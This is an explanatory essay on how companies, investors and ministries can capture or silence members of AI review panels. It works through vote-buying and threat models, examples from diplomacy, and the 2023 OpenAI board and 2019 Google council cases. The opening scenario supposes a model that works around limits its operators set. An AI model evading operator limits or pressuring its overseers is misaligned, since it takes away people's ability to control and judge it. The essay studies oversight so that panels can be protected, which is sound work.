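# How coalitions capture or silence members of AI oversight and review panels, and how panels can be protected

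## What AI review panels do, and what it means to capture or silence a member

An AI review panel is a group of people or organisations that judges an AI system, or the company behind it, on behalf of people who cannot check for themselves. Some panels are committees of a company's board. Others are outside expert boards, audit teams, government institutes or intergovernmental panels. A panel's finding can delay a product worth billions, so companies, investors and ministries have reasons to influence it. They can do so by argument, or by making members worse off for judging honestly.

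### A panel of seven

A hypothetical panel has seven members. The developer under review has finished a new model and may release it only if at least four members approve. All seven have read the same test results, in which the model sometimes works around limits that its operators set. Members 1, 2 and 3 think the safeguards are good enough, but members 4, 5, 6 and 7 want another round of tests. If nobody interferes, the panel will vote 4–3 to delay the release.

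The four members who favour delay differ in how exposed they are to pressure. Member 4 is an academic whose term ends this year. Member 5 works for a firm that sells the company other services. Member 6 is a former employee who signed a confidentiality agreement when she left. Member 7 has a secure job and does not much mind being disliked.

Several parties want the panel to approve the model. The company plans to sell shares in the spring, and its largest investor wants the model on the market before then. A ministry regards the model as a national asset. Member 1 hopes to chair the panel next year and would like to deliver the result the ministry wants.

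The parties are one vote short. At 4–3, each of the four votes for delay is *decisive*, meaning that changing it alone would change the decision. If five members favoured delay, no single vote would be decisive and the parties would have to turn two. In general, when *d* ≥ 4 members favour delay, the parties must turn *d* − 3 of them.

Whether keeping Member 4 away from the vote helps the company also depends on the default rule. Approval takes four positive votes here, so her absence doesn't help unless someone more favorable to the company replaces her. If the company could release unless four members objected, her absence alone would be enough to let the release go ahead.

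### Who appoints, pays, opens the door and publishes

Real panels differ in who holds four powers over them. The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind of body.

| Kind of body | Who appoints the members | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of the company's board | The board of directors | The company | Management | The company |
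| Outside board with company funding | Trustees whom the company chose | The company, through a trust | The company | The outside board |
| Hired auditor or verification organisation | The auditor, once the company has picked the auditor | Usually the company | The company | Auditor and company, under their contract |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The developer, by agreement | The institute, within that agreement |
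| Intergovernmental panel | Member governments | Member governments | Nobody in particular: it works mostly from published research | The panel, often with governments approving the summary |

The second row is based on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Meta's platforms, not AI models. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The last row follows the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as a comparison from outside AI.

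The third row is changing fastest. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body, licensed or designated by a public authority, that checks AI systems against set criteria. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations become IVOs, but it doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues write that, for now, the companies that build the most advanced models largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read.

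Even within one company the terms vary, and the company may have a veto over some reviewers' reports but not others. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to take in embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for this work but has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. About a week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and said that METR would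 publish its results.

No company appoints or pays the staff of government institutes, but the institutes can still depend on others for the means to test AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces the roles of ten national institutes in three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 exercise, but no document shows that it ran a model. The paper therefore defines independent evaluation as freedom from undue influence by both the developer and whoever supplies the computers, data and access. It adds two practical conditions, that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and that they can keep working over time.

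### Coalition, honest member, silencing, capture

A **coalition** is two or more actors, inside or outside the panel, who act together to steer its findings. The company, the investor, the ministry and Member 1 all want approval, but that shared goal alone does not make them a coalition. The ministry and the company would form one if, for example, they agreed that the ministry would let Member 4's term lapse and the company would praise her replacement. A single actor can also apply pressure, but a coalition can combine powers that its members hold separately, such as the company's control over access to the model and the ministry's control over who sits on the panel.

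An **honest member** reports what he or she believes the evidence shows, whether or not that belief is right. Members 2 and 3 may be honest in voting to approve. The definition applies equally to votes for release and votes for delay, so a campaign group that frightened Member 2 into voting for delay would do the same wrong as a company that frightened Member 4 into voting to approve.

**Silencing** means making a member withhold a judgement they still hold. If Member 4 still thinks the model is unsafe but votes to approve it because she wants another term, she has been silenced. This doesn't apply if she changes her mind because the company shows her new test data.

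**Capture** is a lasting state in which a panel's findings serve an interested party rather than the panel's mandate. A panel can reach a wrong conclusion that pleases a company without being captured. A workable test is whether the findings change with the party's interests. Suppose a panel wrongly approves a company's model, then reviews a competitor's model with similar test results, and the company now wants a delay. A captured panel would recommend the delay, while a panel that was merely too lenient would approve the second model too.

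Silencing happens to individual members, while capture applies to the panel as a whole, and either can occur without the other. One member voting out of fear in a single case does not mean the panel is captured. A panel may be captured without anyone threatening its members if they were all chosen from a list of people friendly to the coalition.

Open lobbying, honest disagreement and groupthink can resemble capture or silencing, but they are different. Lobbying is the closest. The company may send engineers to the panel, argue that further tests are pointless and publish its case. As long as members who remain unconvinced face no penalty, it is persuading them with reasons, and a panel needs some of this because the company knows its own model best. A 4–3 vote usually reflects honest disagreement, since test results for new models are ambiguous and competent people weigh them differently.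 Groupthink is a drift towards agreement in which members stop looking for objections. It can ruin a finding, but if there is no penalty for dissent, nobody has been silenced, and a rule against retaliation would not help.

#### A member removed for real misconduct

Suppose Member 6 copies the model's confidential design documents and gives them to a friend at a rival company. The panel hears her side, states its reason and dismisses her. Her dismissal removes a vote for delay, which pleases the company under review. Is this silencing?

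On these facts, the panel did not silence her. It dismissed her for mishandling proprietary information, not for her opinion of the model, and would have dismissed any other member for the same act. Kalkar and colleagues themselves propose that evaluators who do this should lose their certification.

Suppose also that Member 2, who favours approval, leaked documents last year and received a private warning. The charge against Member 6 is still true, but the difference in treatment suggests that she is being punished for her vote, and Members 4, 5 and 7 can see that too. Checking whether the charge is true is therefore too weak a test. A better test is whether a member with the opposite view would have received the same penalty, but applying it requires a record of earlier cases, which a young panel does not have.

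#### A panel with one school of thought

In the other hard case, all seven members trained in the same few laboratories, worry about the same risks and vote 7–0 to approve, though no one threatened them. Kalkar and colleagues relay a warning that today's evaluators already risk such a "monoculture". They accept that evaluators may have views, but ask that those views not determine the finding in advance.

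Nobody has silenced these seven members. Whether the panel is captured depends on what happens when the school's doctrine conflicts with the company's interest. If members then follow the doctrine, the panel is narrow and will miss whatever the doctrine misses, but it isn't captured. The company can still capture the panel if it helps choose the members, because it can favour one school this year and another when its interests shift. Every member will have voted sincerely throughout. In a 2024 interview study, one policy expert described this method, saying that industry can support people whose real commitments "happen to line up with theirs" and doesn't need to pay anyone to change their mind. The votes look the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to examine the appointments.

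### Where the idea of capture comes from

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him as saying that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. Stigler treated regulation as a good that can be bought. A few firms each stand to gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they pay for lawyers, experts and political support. Millions of people each lose a little, so they seldom find it worthwhile to take part. The stakes are similarly uneven for the seven-member panel, because approval is worth a great deal of money to the company and nobody in the general public has a comparable reason to follow the vote.

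In Stigler's version of capture, established firms typically want more regulation, such as licences that keep newcomers out. Such a firm might press a panel to delay a rival. Later writers widened the idea. Ernesto Dal Bó, in a 2006 review, counts as capture any process by which special interests affect state intervention, including pressure for weak rules or none.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early account of regulatory capture in AI. Wei and colleagues apply the term only when industry influence, through an identifiable mechanism, has led to a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. Successful lobbying for a good policy therefore does not count. The weakest part of this definition is "the public interest", since their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Capture of a review panel is easier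 to judge, because the panel's decisions can be compared with its mandate, provided the mandate is clearly written.

Wei and colleagues sorted industry influence into 15 mechanisms and held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly American, in January and February 2024. Experts brought up agenda-setting (steering which problems and measures get attention) in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10 and the selective release of information in 9. Most feared rules that were too weak. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect market competition, which is the central concern of the older theory. Most also thought that US policy on general-purpose AI was not captured at the time.

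One mechanism on the list, "private threats", comes close to silencing. It covers explicit or implicit threats of lawsuits, damage to reputation or other harm, made to stop a policy or its enforcement. Wei and colleagues considered these threats less relevant to the United States and left them out of their main discussion, and no interviewee reported that companies were using them. This is some evidence that threats were rare in Washington in early 2024, but it is weak evidence about review panels, because the interviews concerned government policy and a person who has given in to a threat has little reason to mention it.

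### What the 2026 taxonomy adds

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories. One category, "elusion of law", covers conduct against the letter or spirit of the law, including bribery and retaliation against whistleblowers and authorities. The taxonomy also includes ways that government officials take an active part, such as holding shares in companies their own office oversees, or repeating the industry's framing and ignoring every other. It therefore fits the ministry in the seven-member case better than a theory in which only companies act.

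Birhane and colleagues tested their taxonomy on 100 news articles and found 249 instances of its mechanisms. Disregard for existing laws appeared more often than one might expect from a literature about lobbying. The counts should be treated with caution. Two people labelled each article independently, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. The choice of articles affected the results even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles taken from a collection researchers had compiled on the topic, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters stories found through a systematic search. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list is useful for knowing what to look for, but it can't be used to estimate how likely any mechanism is to affect a given panel.

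Both taxonomies are mainly about legislatures, agencies and public debate. Wei and colleagues briefly discuss auditors and standards bodies as "private regulators" through which companies influence policy indirectly, and mention advisory councils in a footnote. Writers on AI auditing come closer to the subject of review panels, but they too usually discuss the capture of organisations rather than individual members. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses "evaluator capture" for the risk that an evaluator's results become less informative because it depends on revenue from the companies it tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a body overseeing auditors could come under the influence of a government, the AI industry or the auditors themselves, and recommends a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries.

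Capturing an agency can take years because it has a statute, a budget and hundreds of career staff. A coalition that needs one vote on a review panel only has to influence one person, such as Member 4, whose contract ends in December. She will speak up only if doing so is worth more to her than the punishment she expects, so the coalition can silence her by raising that punishment or making speaking up worth less to her.

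## How bribes and threats can turn a majority

Member 4's choice fits into a single inequality. Let *e* be the value she places on voting honestly whatever the result, perhaps because colleagues she respects will read the record. Let *v* be the value she places on the panel reaching the right result, and *d* the chance that her vote is decisive. Against these stand *c*, what the punishment would cost her, and *q*, the chance that the coalition identifies her and punishes her. She dissents if

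*e* + *d* · *v* > *q* · *c*

This is the **dissent condition**. It is a rough expected-value sketch, and the numbers below only illustrate how it behaves.

### Why silence can sustain itself

Suppose *e* = 1, *v* = 10, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 4. The expected punishment is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If Member 4 thinks her vote can't change the result, *d* is 0 and the left side is 1, so she stays silent. If she thinks it has a 30% chance of being decisive, the left side is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, so she speaks. The two sides are equal when *d* = 0.1, so she speaks if she thinks the chance is higher than 10%.

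Her estimate of *d* depends on how she expects her colleagues to vote. Members 1, 2 and 3 will approve the model, so her vote for delay decides the matter only if Members 5, 6 and 7 all vote for delay too. If she gives each of them, independently, a two-thirds chance of doing so, *d* is (2/3)³, or about 0.3, and she dissents. If she lowers that chance to 40%, *d* drops to 0.064 and she keeps quiet, even though the punishment and her view of the model are unchanged.

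Members 5, 6 and 7 make the same calculation about her. If all four expect the others to hold out, each vote is certain to be decisive, the left side is 11, and all four dissent. If all four expect the others to give in, *d* is zero for everyone and nobody dissents, though all four still want the delay. In both cases the members' expectations come true, so neither pattern corrects itself. A coalition can therefore suppress dissent just by making members doubt one another. For example, a rumour that Member 5 has already agreed to approve costs nothing to spread and may silence Member 4.

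Adding a fifth supporter of delay does not necessarily help. Any of the five who is sure that the other four will speak is tempted to stay silent and leave the risk to them. If two stay silent, the panel approves the model.

The term *e* is different because it doesn't depend on what the other members do. With these numbers, a member speaks even when *d* is zero if *e* rises above 2, if *c* falls below 2, or if *q* falls below 0.25. A safeguard that causes any one of these changes protects a member who has no faith in her colleagues.

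The sketch leaves out at least two things. People with a mortgage may fear a small chance of ruin far more than *q* · *c* suggests. The chance of punishment may also fall as the number of dissenters grows, since a company that would drop one consultant may hesitate to drop four. That would strengthen both patterns, making lone dissent more dangerous and joint dissent safer.

### Seven votes for 0.7

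In *Bribing Voters* (2007), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó shows that an outsider can steer a committee's vote at no cost if the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. Such an offer works by leading every member to believe that her vote doesn't matter.

Dal Bó's 2004 working paper opens with three neighbours who jointly own a green area. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses, which all three would hate, and two votes are enough to sell. She promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss of the green if that vote is decisive. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer owes only three pennies.

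The same offer works on a panel of seven. Suppose, for this example, that all seven members oppose the model's release, that each suffers a loss of 10 if the panel approves it, and that none of them cares how she herself votes. Approval takes four votes. The company promises each member 11 if her vote to approve is decisive and 0.1 if it isn't. Each member's position then looks like this:

| How many of the other six approve | Her payoff if she votes for delay | Her payoff if she votes to approve |
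|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 (the panel delays either way) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Exactly 3 (her vote decides) | 0 | −10 + 11 = 1 |
| 4, 5 or 6 (the panel approves either way) | −10 | −10 + 0.1 = −9.9 |

Voting to approve leaves her better off in every row, so she doesn't need to guess how the others will vote. All seven members vote to approve. Only four votes were needed, so no single vote was decisive, and the company pays 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 in total, while the members together lose 70.

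Promising each other beforehand to vote for delay wouldn't protect the panel members, because each would still do better by approving. The offers have put them in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off when each person makes the choice that is best for them individually.

The result also reverses the usual argument for having a panel. A single reviewer with the same dislike of the model would want at least 10 to approve it. A company that valued early release at 5 would never pay that, yet it could buy all seven members of the panel. Dal Bó attributes this to each member's limited control over the outcome. Unless the panel's decisions must be unanimous, it can do something that hurts a member without her consent, so she will sell her consent for little.

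The scheme is cheap because the company buys more votes than it needs. In the divided panel, three members already favour approval, so the company needs one more vote. If it makes the offer only to Member 4, her vote is decisive and the company owes her 11. If it makes the same offer to Members 4 and 5, both approve, the vote is 5–2, and the company owes 0.2 in total. Dal Bó also finds that this kind of influence can produce majorities with one vote to spare, large majorities and unanimous votes, so an investigator who looked only at one-vote margins would miss these cases.

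Instead of offering cash, a company might let it be known that it would find a good position for any reviewer whose reputation suffered because she cast the deciding vote in its favor. If the panel votes 7–0 for the company, no single vote was decisive, so the company doesn't have to find anyone a position.

### What makes the panel more expensive

The near-zero price depends on strong assumptions. The company must see how each member voted, and the members must believe its promises. Members must care about the result but not about how they themselves vote. They may talk to one another but cannot sign binding contracts, and the company must be the only briber.

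If votes are secret and the company learns only the panel's decision, it can no longer pay extra for a decisive vote and has to compensate four members in full, which costs slightly more than 40. The price is the same if the company can see the votes but can only offer each member a fixed sum for approving. The vote count has to be secret as well as the names. Dal Bó notes that more complicated offers, tied to the number of votes, could again bring the price close to zero, although the briber would have to announce them openly and they could fail if members voted unpredictably.

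Bribery also costs more when members care about how they themselves vote. If an honest vote is worth *e* = 1 to each member, as in the dissent condition, the company must pay a little more than 1 even for a vote that isn't decisive. Five votes then cost about 5.5 instead of 0.5, which is still far below the 44 or so needed to compensate four members for both the bad result and the dishonest vote. In Dal Bó's three-member case, paying extra for decisive votes stops saving money only when a member values an honest vote more than twice as much as the right result.

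Members who refuse every offer have a more abrupt effect, and the third protects the panel far more than the first two. If two of the seven members are incorruptible, the company can still buy the other five votes for 0.5. If three are, the company needs all four remaining votes, so each one is decisive and the cost jumps to 44.

Whether members would believe the promise is harder to judge. No court will enforce an illegal bargain, and the company would owe 44 if exactly four members approved. A member who thinks she has only an even chance of being paid values the promised 11 at 5.5, less than her loss of 10, so approving is no longer always her best move. The company could promise 21 instead, at no extra cost if everyone approved, but a bigger promise is also less believable. Dal Bó assumes that members believe the offer, and he defends this with the case of a large corporation that faces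 one committee after another and wants a reputation for paying.

Members could also protect themselves with a contract requiring anyone who votes to approve to compensate those who don't. This takes money and a means of enforcement. Dal Bó suggests that political parties do something similar for legislators, but review panels seldom have an equivalent. A unanimity rule also defeats the scheme, because every approving vote is then decisive, but it gives each member a veto. An opposing briber would raise the price of votes above near zero, unless making offers costs a little and that briber decides to stay out. An AI panel may never attract a second briber, for the reason Stigler gave about the scattered public.

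Economists disagree about whether committees resist capture better than individuals. *A capture theory of committees* (2018) holds that one purpose of a committee may be to make outside influence more expensive. If so, it can make sense to seat members who add no information, and the best committee is larger when outsiders have more at stake. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* finds, by contrast, that bribing extra members weakens resistance because each member's vote becomes less likely to be decisive, even when bribed members can coordinate on the voting pattern they like best. The disagreement depends largely on which offers a briber can make. Adding members protects a panel only if the briber is limited to a flat price per vote, in which case a seven-member panel costs 40 to bribe, compared with 10 for a single member. If the briber can pay separately for decisive votes, the seven-member panel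 costs 0.7.

There is little direct evidence that anyone uses decisive-vote bribes. Dal Bó offers his result as one explanation for a puzzle in American politics, where interest groups appear to gain favours worth far more than they spend. He cites data in which the average ratio of benefits to spending is around 10,000. His model could explain such a ratio, but so could groups using threats to save on bribes.

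### A threat that works costs nothing to carry out

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models bribes and threats together. The title, which means "silver or lead?", is the question Colombian drug cartels sent to newly appointed judges. In the model, a pressure group offers an official a bribe and threatens to punish him if he refuses. Giving in would harm him, through guilt or the risk of getting caught. He gives in if the bribe plus the threatened punishment is at least as large as that harm. If the harm is 10 and the threatened punishment is 6, a bribe of 4 is enough.

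A group pays a bribe when the official obeys, but it bears the cost of a punishment only when he doesn't. If a punishment costs the group 20 and nine officials in ten obey, the threat costs an average of 2 per official. If everyone obeys, it costs nothing. This lower cost lets groups with less at stake, which could not have afforded the full bribe, influence officials too. Because a group doesn't have to punish officials who obey, a lack of visible retaliation around a panel is poor evidence that nobody is making threats.

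*Bribing Voters* rules out negative payments, but the same arithmetic works for threats. Suppose the company threatens each of the seven members with a loss of 11 for a decisive vote for delay and 0.1 for any other vote for delay. If a member's vote is decisive, she loses 11 by voting for delay and 10 by voting for approval. If it isn't, she loses an extra 0.1 by voting for delay and doesn't change the outcome. All seven members therefore vote for approval, whatever they expect the others to do, and the company doesn't even pay the 0.7 in bribes.

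The official in *Plata o Plomo?* is worse off whether he refuses or gives in. If he refuses, the punishment takes 6 from him. If he gives in, he receives 4 but loses 10 by complying, for a net loss of 6. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that more able people earn more in private work, and that people apply for office only if it pays at least as well. With a salary of 100 and no threats, people who could earn up to 100 elsewhere will apply. With the threat, only those who could earn up to 94 will. A higher salary attracts more able people, but at any given salary the threat lowers the ability of the best applicant. Honesty makes no difference to who applies, because the group leaves honest and corruptible officials equally badly off.

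For an AI panel, this would mean that the researchers with the best alternatives are the first to decline to serve. The panel could then miss flaws in an AI system even if no one pressured it to. But the model measures ability by outside pay, and some excellent reviewers earn little and have few other offers.

An official can bend to threats without taking any money. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) studies groups that use only threats and finds that they may lead honest and able leaders to choose bad policies and put off reforms the public needs. Di Tella told ProMarket, the Stigler Center's publication on economics, that he had known good people in government who took no bribes and still couldn't deliver good regulation. Their parties often left them to face smear campaigns and long lawsuits alone.

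*Capture by Threat* recommends making pressure harder to exert and public office more rewarding. On a review panel, a well-paid seat gives a member a reason to do the job properly if the public decides whether she keeps it. But if the ministry in the coalition decides, it can also threaten to take her salary away, which raises *c*.

Dal Bó and colleagues give an example from Colombia, far outside AI. In June 2002 the FARC guerrillas demanded that 463 of the 1,098 mayors in one region resign, threatening kidnapping and murder. Two months later the guerrillas had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned. The International Commission of Jurists counted death threats against 1,600 of the country's 4,500 judges. These cases show that a few punishments can move many people. They illustrate the model but don't test it, and no AI reviewer faces anything like them.

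In a milder example from 2002, Clare Leaver studied American utility regulators whose future careers companies could hurt by releasing damaging information. States where regulators served shorter terms tended to review utilities' earnings less often and have higher household electricity prices. This is closer to Member 4's position, because a regulator whose term ends soon has to think about the next job. However, this is only a correlation, and states with short terms may differ in other ways.

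*Plata o Plomo?* finds that legal immunity can make officials harder or easier to capture, depending on how well the courts work. Immunity shields honest officials from malicious lawsuits, but it also shields corrupt ones from lawsuits they deserve. Suppose an official has a salary of 10, a moral cost of 5 for giving in and a threatened punishment of 10 through the courts. If the courts catch only 10% of bribe-takers and throw out only 10% of malicious cases, the group can capture the official with the threat alone. Full immunity would force it to pay a bribe of 5. If the courts catch half of bribe-takers and throw out half of malicious cases, the group needs a bribe of 10 without immunity and only 5 with it. This favours protecting panel members from meritless lawsuits over protecting them from every accusation.

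### Why anyone believes the threat

Carrying out a threat is usually a waste of money once the vote is over. If Member 4 has dissented and the panel has delayed the model, suing her would only bring the company legal bills and bad press, so she might reason that it won't sue.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, explain why a pressure group might punish an official who refuses it, even when the punishment seems pointless. In their model, one lasting group deals with a series of officials, each of whom knows what happened to the earlier ones. Most groups are calculating and would skip a pointless punishment, but a few are vindictive and always punish. An official can't tell which kind he faces, so a calculating group has a reason to punish early refusals and pass for a vindictive one. It pays for the punishment once and recovers the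 money through smaller bribes later.

When many officials remain, even a slight suspicion that the group is vindictive can make a calculating group punish every refusal. In the paper's numerical illustration, the group loses 1 by punishing, and an official loses 1.3 if punished and 3 by giving in. With ten officials to go, the paper's formula implies that a calculating group will punish every refusal if officials see at least about a 0.1% chance that it is vindictive. That threshold is about 6% with five to go and 77% with two. While punishment is certain, the group pays a bribe of 1.7 instead of 3. A calculating group doesn't punish the last official, because there are no later officials to intimidate.

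This puts a developer that expects dozens of reviews in a strong position against a reviewer who will serve once. A company facing its last review has much less reason to follow through. The mechanism also depends on later reviewers hearing about a punishment. A company that wants to frighten them without alarming the public would prefer the news to circulate only within the profession.

### Who in the coalition pays for the punishment

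In the reputation model, one player bears the whole cost of punishing, but a coalition has to divide it. Suppose the company, the investor and the ministry would each gain 6 if later reviewers kept quiet, and a lawsuit against Member 4 costs 9. The lawsuit is worthwhile for the group, which gains 18 in total, but not for any one of them who brings it alone and pays 9 to gain 6. They could pay 3 each, but each would do better by letting the other two pay, and a court is unlikely to enforce an agreement to intimidate a reviewer. So all three may want the lawsuit and still fail to bring it. If Member 4 sees this, she can take the threat less seriously.

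Coalitions overcome the problem most easily when one party has enough at stake to pay the whole cost. If the company alone gained 12, it would sue, and the others would benefit without paying. This is likely in AI review, where one developer often gains the most from an approval.

A coalition can also use the cheapest method available to any of its members. The ministry may be able to let Member 4's term lapse at almost no cost, leaving no bill to share. Dal Bó and colleagues draw a related conclusion from their reputation model, that pressure groups should value members with known contacts in the media and the courts. Taking away one party's cheap method can therefore weaken the whole coalition by sending it back to the lawsuit and the argument over who pays for it.

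Repeated dealings also make punishment easier to organise. If an investor refuses to contribute, the company may leave it out of the next funding round. A trade association doesn't need volunteers because it collects dues before anyone knows which reviewer will cause trouble. Punishment should be hardest to organise in coalitions that have no dominant member and no cheap method, and whose members don't expect to deal with each other again.

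### What a seat on the Security Council attracts

Diplomacy, again used here as a comparison, provides the best measurements of how much more money goes to those who hold votes. Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve two-year terms. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this rotation to measure how a country's aid changes when it joins and leaves the council. While a country held a seat, its aid from the US rose by 59% and its aid from the UN by 8%. The UN increase seems to come mainly from the children's agency UNICEF, which Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes* described as a centre of US influence.

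The timing of the aid fits a payment for votes. Aid rose when a country took its seat and fell back as soon as its term ended. It also rose more in years with important diplomatic events, when a vote should be worth more. Marginal Revolution's *Bribery at the UN* (2006) explains that the economists identified these years by counting *New York Times* stories about the council. In the busiest periods, annual aid to developing countries with temporary seats rose by 166%, according to Mother Jones.

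The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, and depends heavily on which years one counts. The 2004 draft by Kuziemko and Werker reported increases of 77% in American economic aid and 42% in UN development aid for countries serving in a typical important year. One can't compare these figures directly with the 59% and 8%, which describe a country's move onto the council in general.

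The increase in aid does not by itself show that the money bought votes. Game Theory 101's *Bribery on the Security Council* lists other possible reasons for it. The United States may want general goodwill, or it may pay more attention to a country's problems while that country sits on the council. Countries that are more active abroad may also be more likely both to receive aid and to win a seat. The sudden drop in aid at the end of a term counts against this last explanation, since countries don't usually become less active abroad overnight. The drop does not rule out the explanation based on attention, because that attention could end when the country leaves the council. A busy year would also increase that attention.

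The increase is also evidence against the idea of costless capture. If the United States could buy votes with promises it never had to keep, its aid to council members should barely change when they join. The 59% rise suggests that influencing members of a real voting body does cost money, perhaps because governments care how they vote in public or because an offer tied to a decisive vote is too awkward to make. Kuziemko and Werker's result supports a simpler worry for AI panels, which is that a reviewer may start receiving benefits when she takes her seat, before anyone has asked her for a vote, and lose them when she gives it up.

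## Appointing, removing and replacing members

A coalition that controls who fills a seat on the panel may not need to pay or threaten anyone, because it can replace the member. Replacing one member also changes the remaining members' chances of casting a decisive vote and shows them that they could be replaced too.

### What one changed seat does to the other members

Suppose Member 4's term ends and the ministry appoints a successor who favours approval. With Members 1, 2 and 3, that makes four certain votes. Members 5, 6 and 7 can no longer affect the decision, so *d* in the dissent condition falls to zero for all three. With the numbers used earlier, they then vote for approval too. The single appointment turns a 4–3 vote for delay into a 7–0 vote for approval, and anyone reading the minutes would think the whole panel agreed.

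Refusing to renew a member's term requires no charge or hearing, so outsiders can seldom tell whether it was a punishment or ordinary turnover. But the other members may decide it was a punishment and fear the same. Members 5, 6 and 7, for example, might have put their own chance of punishment at 10% before Member 4 lost her seat and at 40% afterwards. That is above 25%, the point past which a member keeps quiet if she thinks her vote can't change the result.

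Dismissing a member mid-term teaches the same lesson faster and in public. But it is riskier for the coalition, which has to give a reason or openly decline to, and staff or newspapers may side with the dismissed member.

An empty seat doesn't help the company if approval takes four positive votes, but other voting rules make vacancies useful to it. If approval takes a majority of the members in office, losing Member 4 produces a 3–3 tie, and losing Member 5 as well produces a 3–2 vote to approve. If at least five members must be present, three vacancies stop the panel from deciding anything, which helps a company that is allowed to release its model if the panel makes no decision. When the chair's post is vacant, an acting chair who hopes to get it permanently is as easy to pressure as Member 4.

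A coalition can also leave every member in place and put the panel under a new superior. The new superior may control the budget, the right to publish and the next round of appointments, so the expected consequences of dissent change for all seven members at once. Even if they know how the old superior treated dissenters, they can only guess how the new one will.

Dissolving the panel removes every member, perhaps because of one person's conduct, so the threat of dissolution gives members a reason to put pressure on each other. If Member 7's dissent might end the panel, Members 5 and 6 may, out of loyalty to the panel's work, ask her to drop it. Dissolution may also discourage dissent on the next panel, because the people invited to join it will know how the last one ended.

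### OpenAI's board, November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's board of directors could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and the directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. One of the six directors, Helen Toner, worked at a Georgetown University research centre. In October she and two co-authors published a paper on how companies and governments can make their promises about AI believable. They wrote that the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry, and they compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot.

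Altman complained to Toner that the paper was harmful to the company, which the Federal Trade Commission was then investigating. She defended it as academic work. Toner later said that Altman misled other directors to try to push her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's view told the *New Yorker* that Altman admitted to being clumsy in trying to get a director removed but denied manipulating the board.

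On 17 November four directors, including Toner, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) relays the more detailed account Toner gave months later. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that executives had come forward with complaints about him, though many were afraid to, and that the directors hid their plans because they feared how he would respond.

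More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Many of them had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back four days after his dismissal. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

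Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the new board, dispute that the old one acted to protect the public. In an article quoted by Channel Futures, they said a review by the law firm WilmerHale had rejected the claim that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. In its March 2024 summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. According to the summary, the directors acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

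If Toner's account is right, the attempt to remove her was an attempt to silence her, because she would have lost her seat for publishing a judgement. The later change of board is harder to classify. Employees may sincerely have believed that the directors were wrecking the company, and the directors had told them very little. Either way, the directors' formal power to dismiss the chief executive was weaker than it looked, because the staff could leave and an investor was ready to hire them.

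Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, describes OpenAI's new directors as apparently less worried about catastrophic harm from AI, and reports that almost half of the company's safety researchers left in the following year. The researchers may have left for many reasons, but their departure fits the expectation that a fight over a few board seats changes what employees think they can achieve by staying.

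### Google's external council, 2019

Pressure to remove a member can also come from people who think the company chose badly. On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of its AI work. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another appointee, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced that he would not serve.

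Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and said the council could not work as intended in the current environment. James responded in the *Washington Post* that she had wanted to help and had met with hostility.

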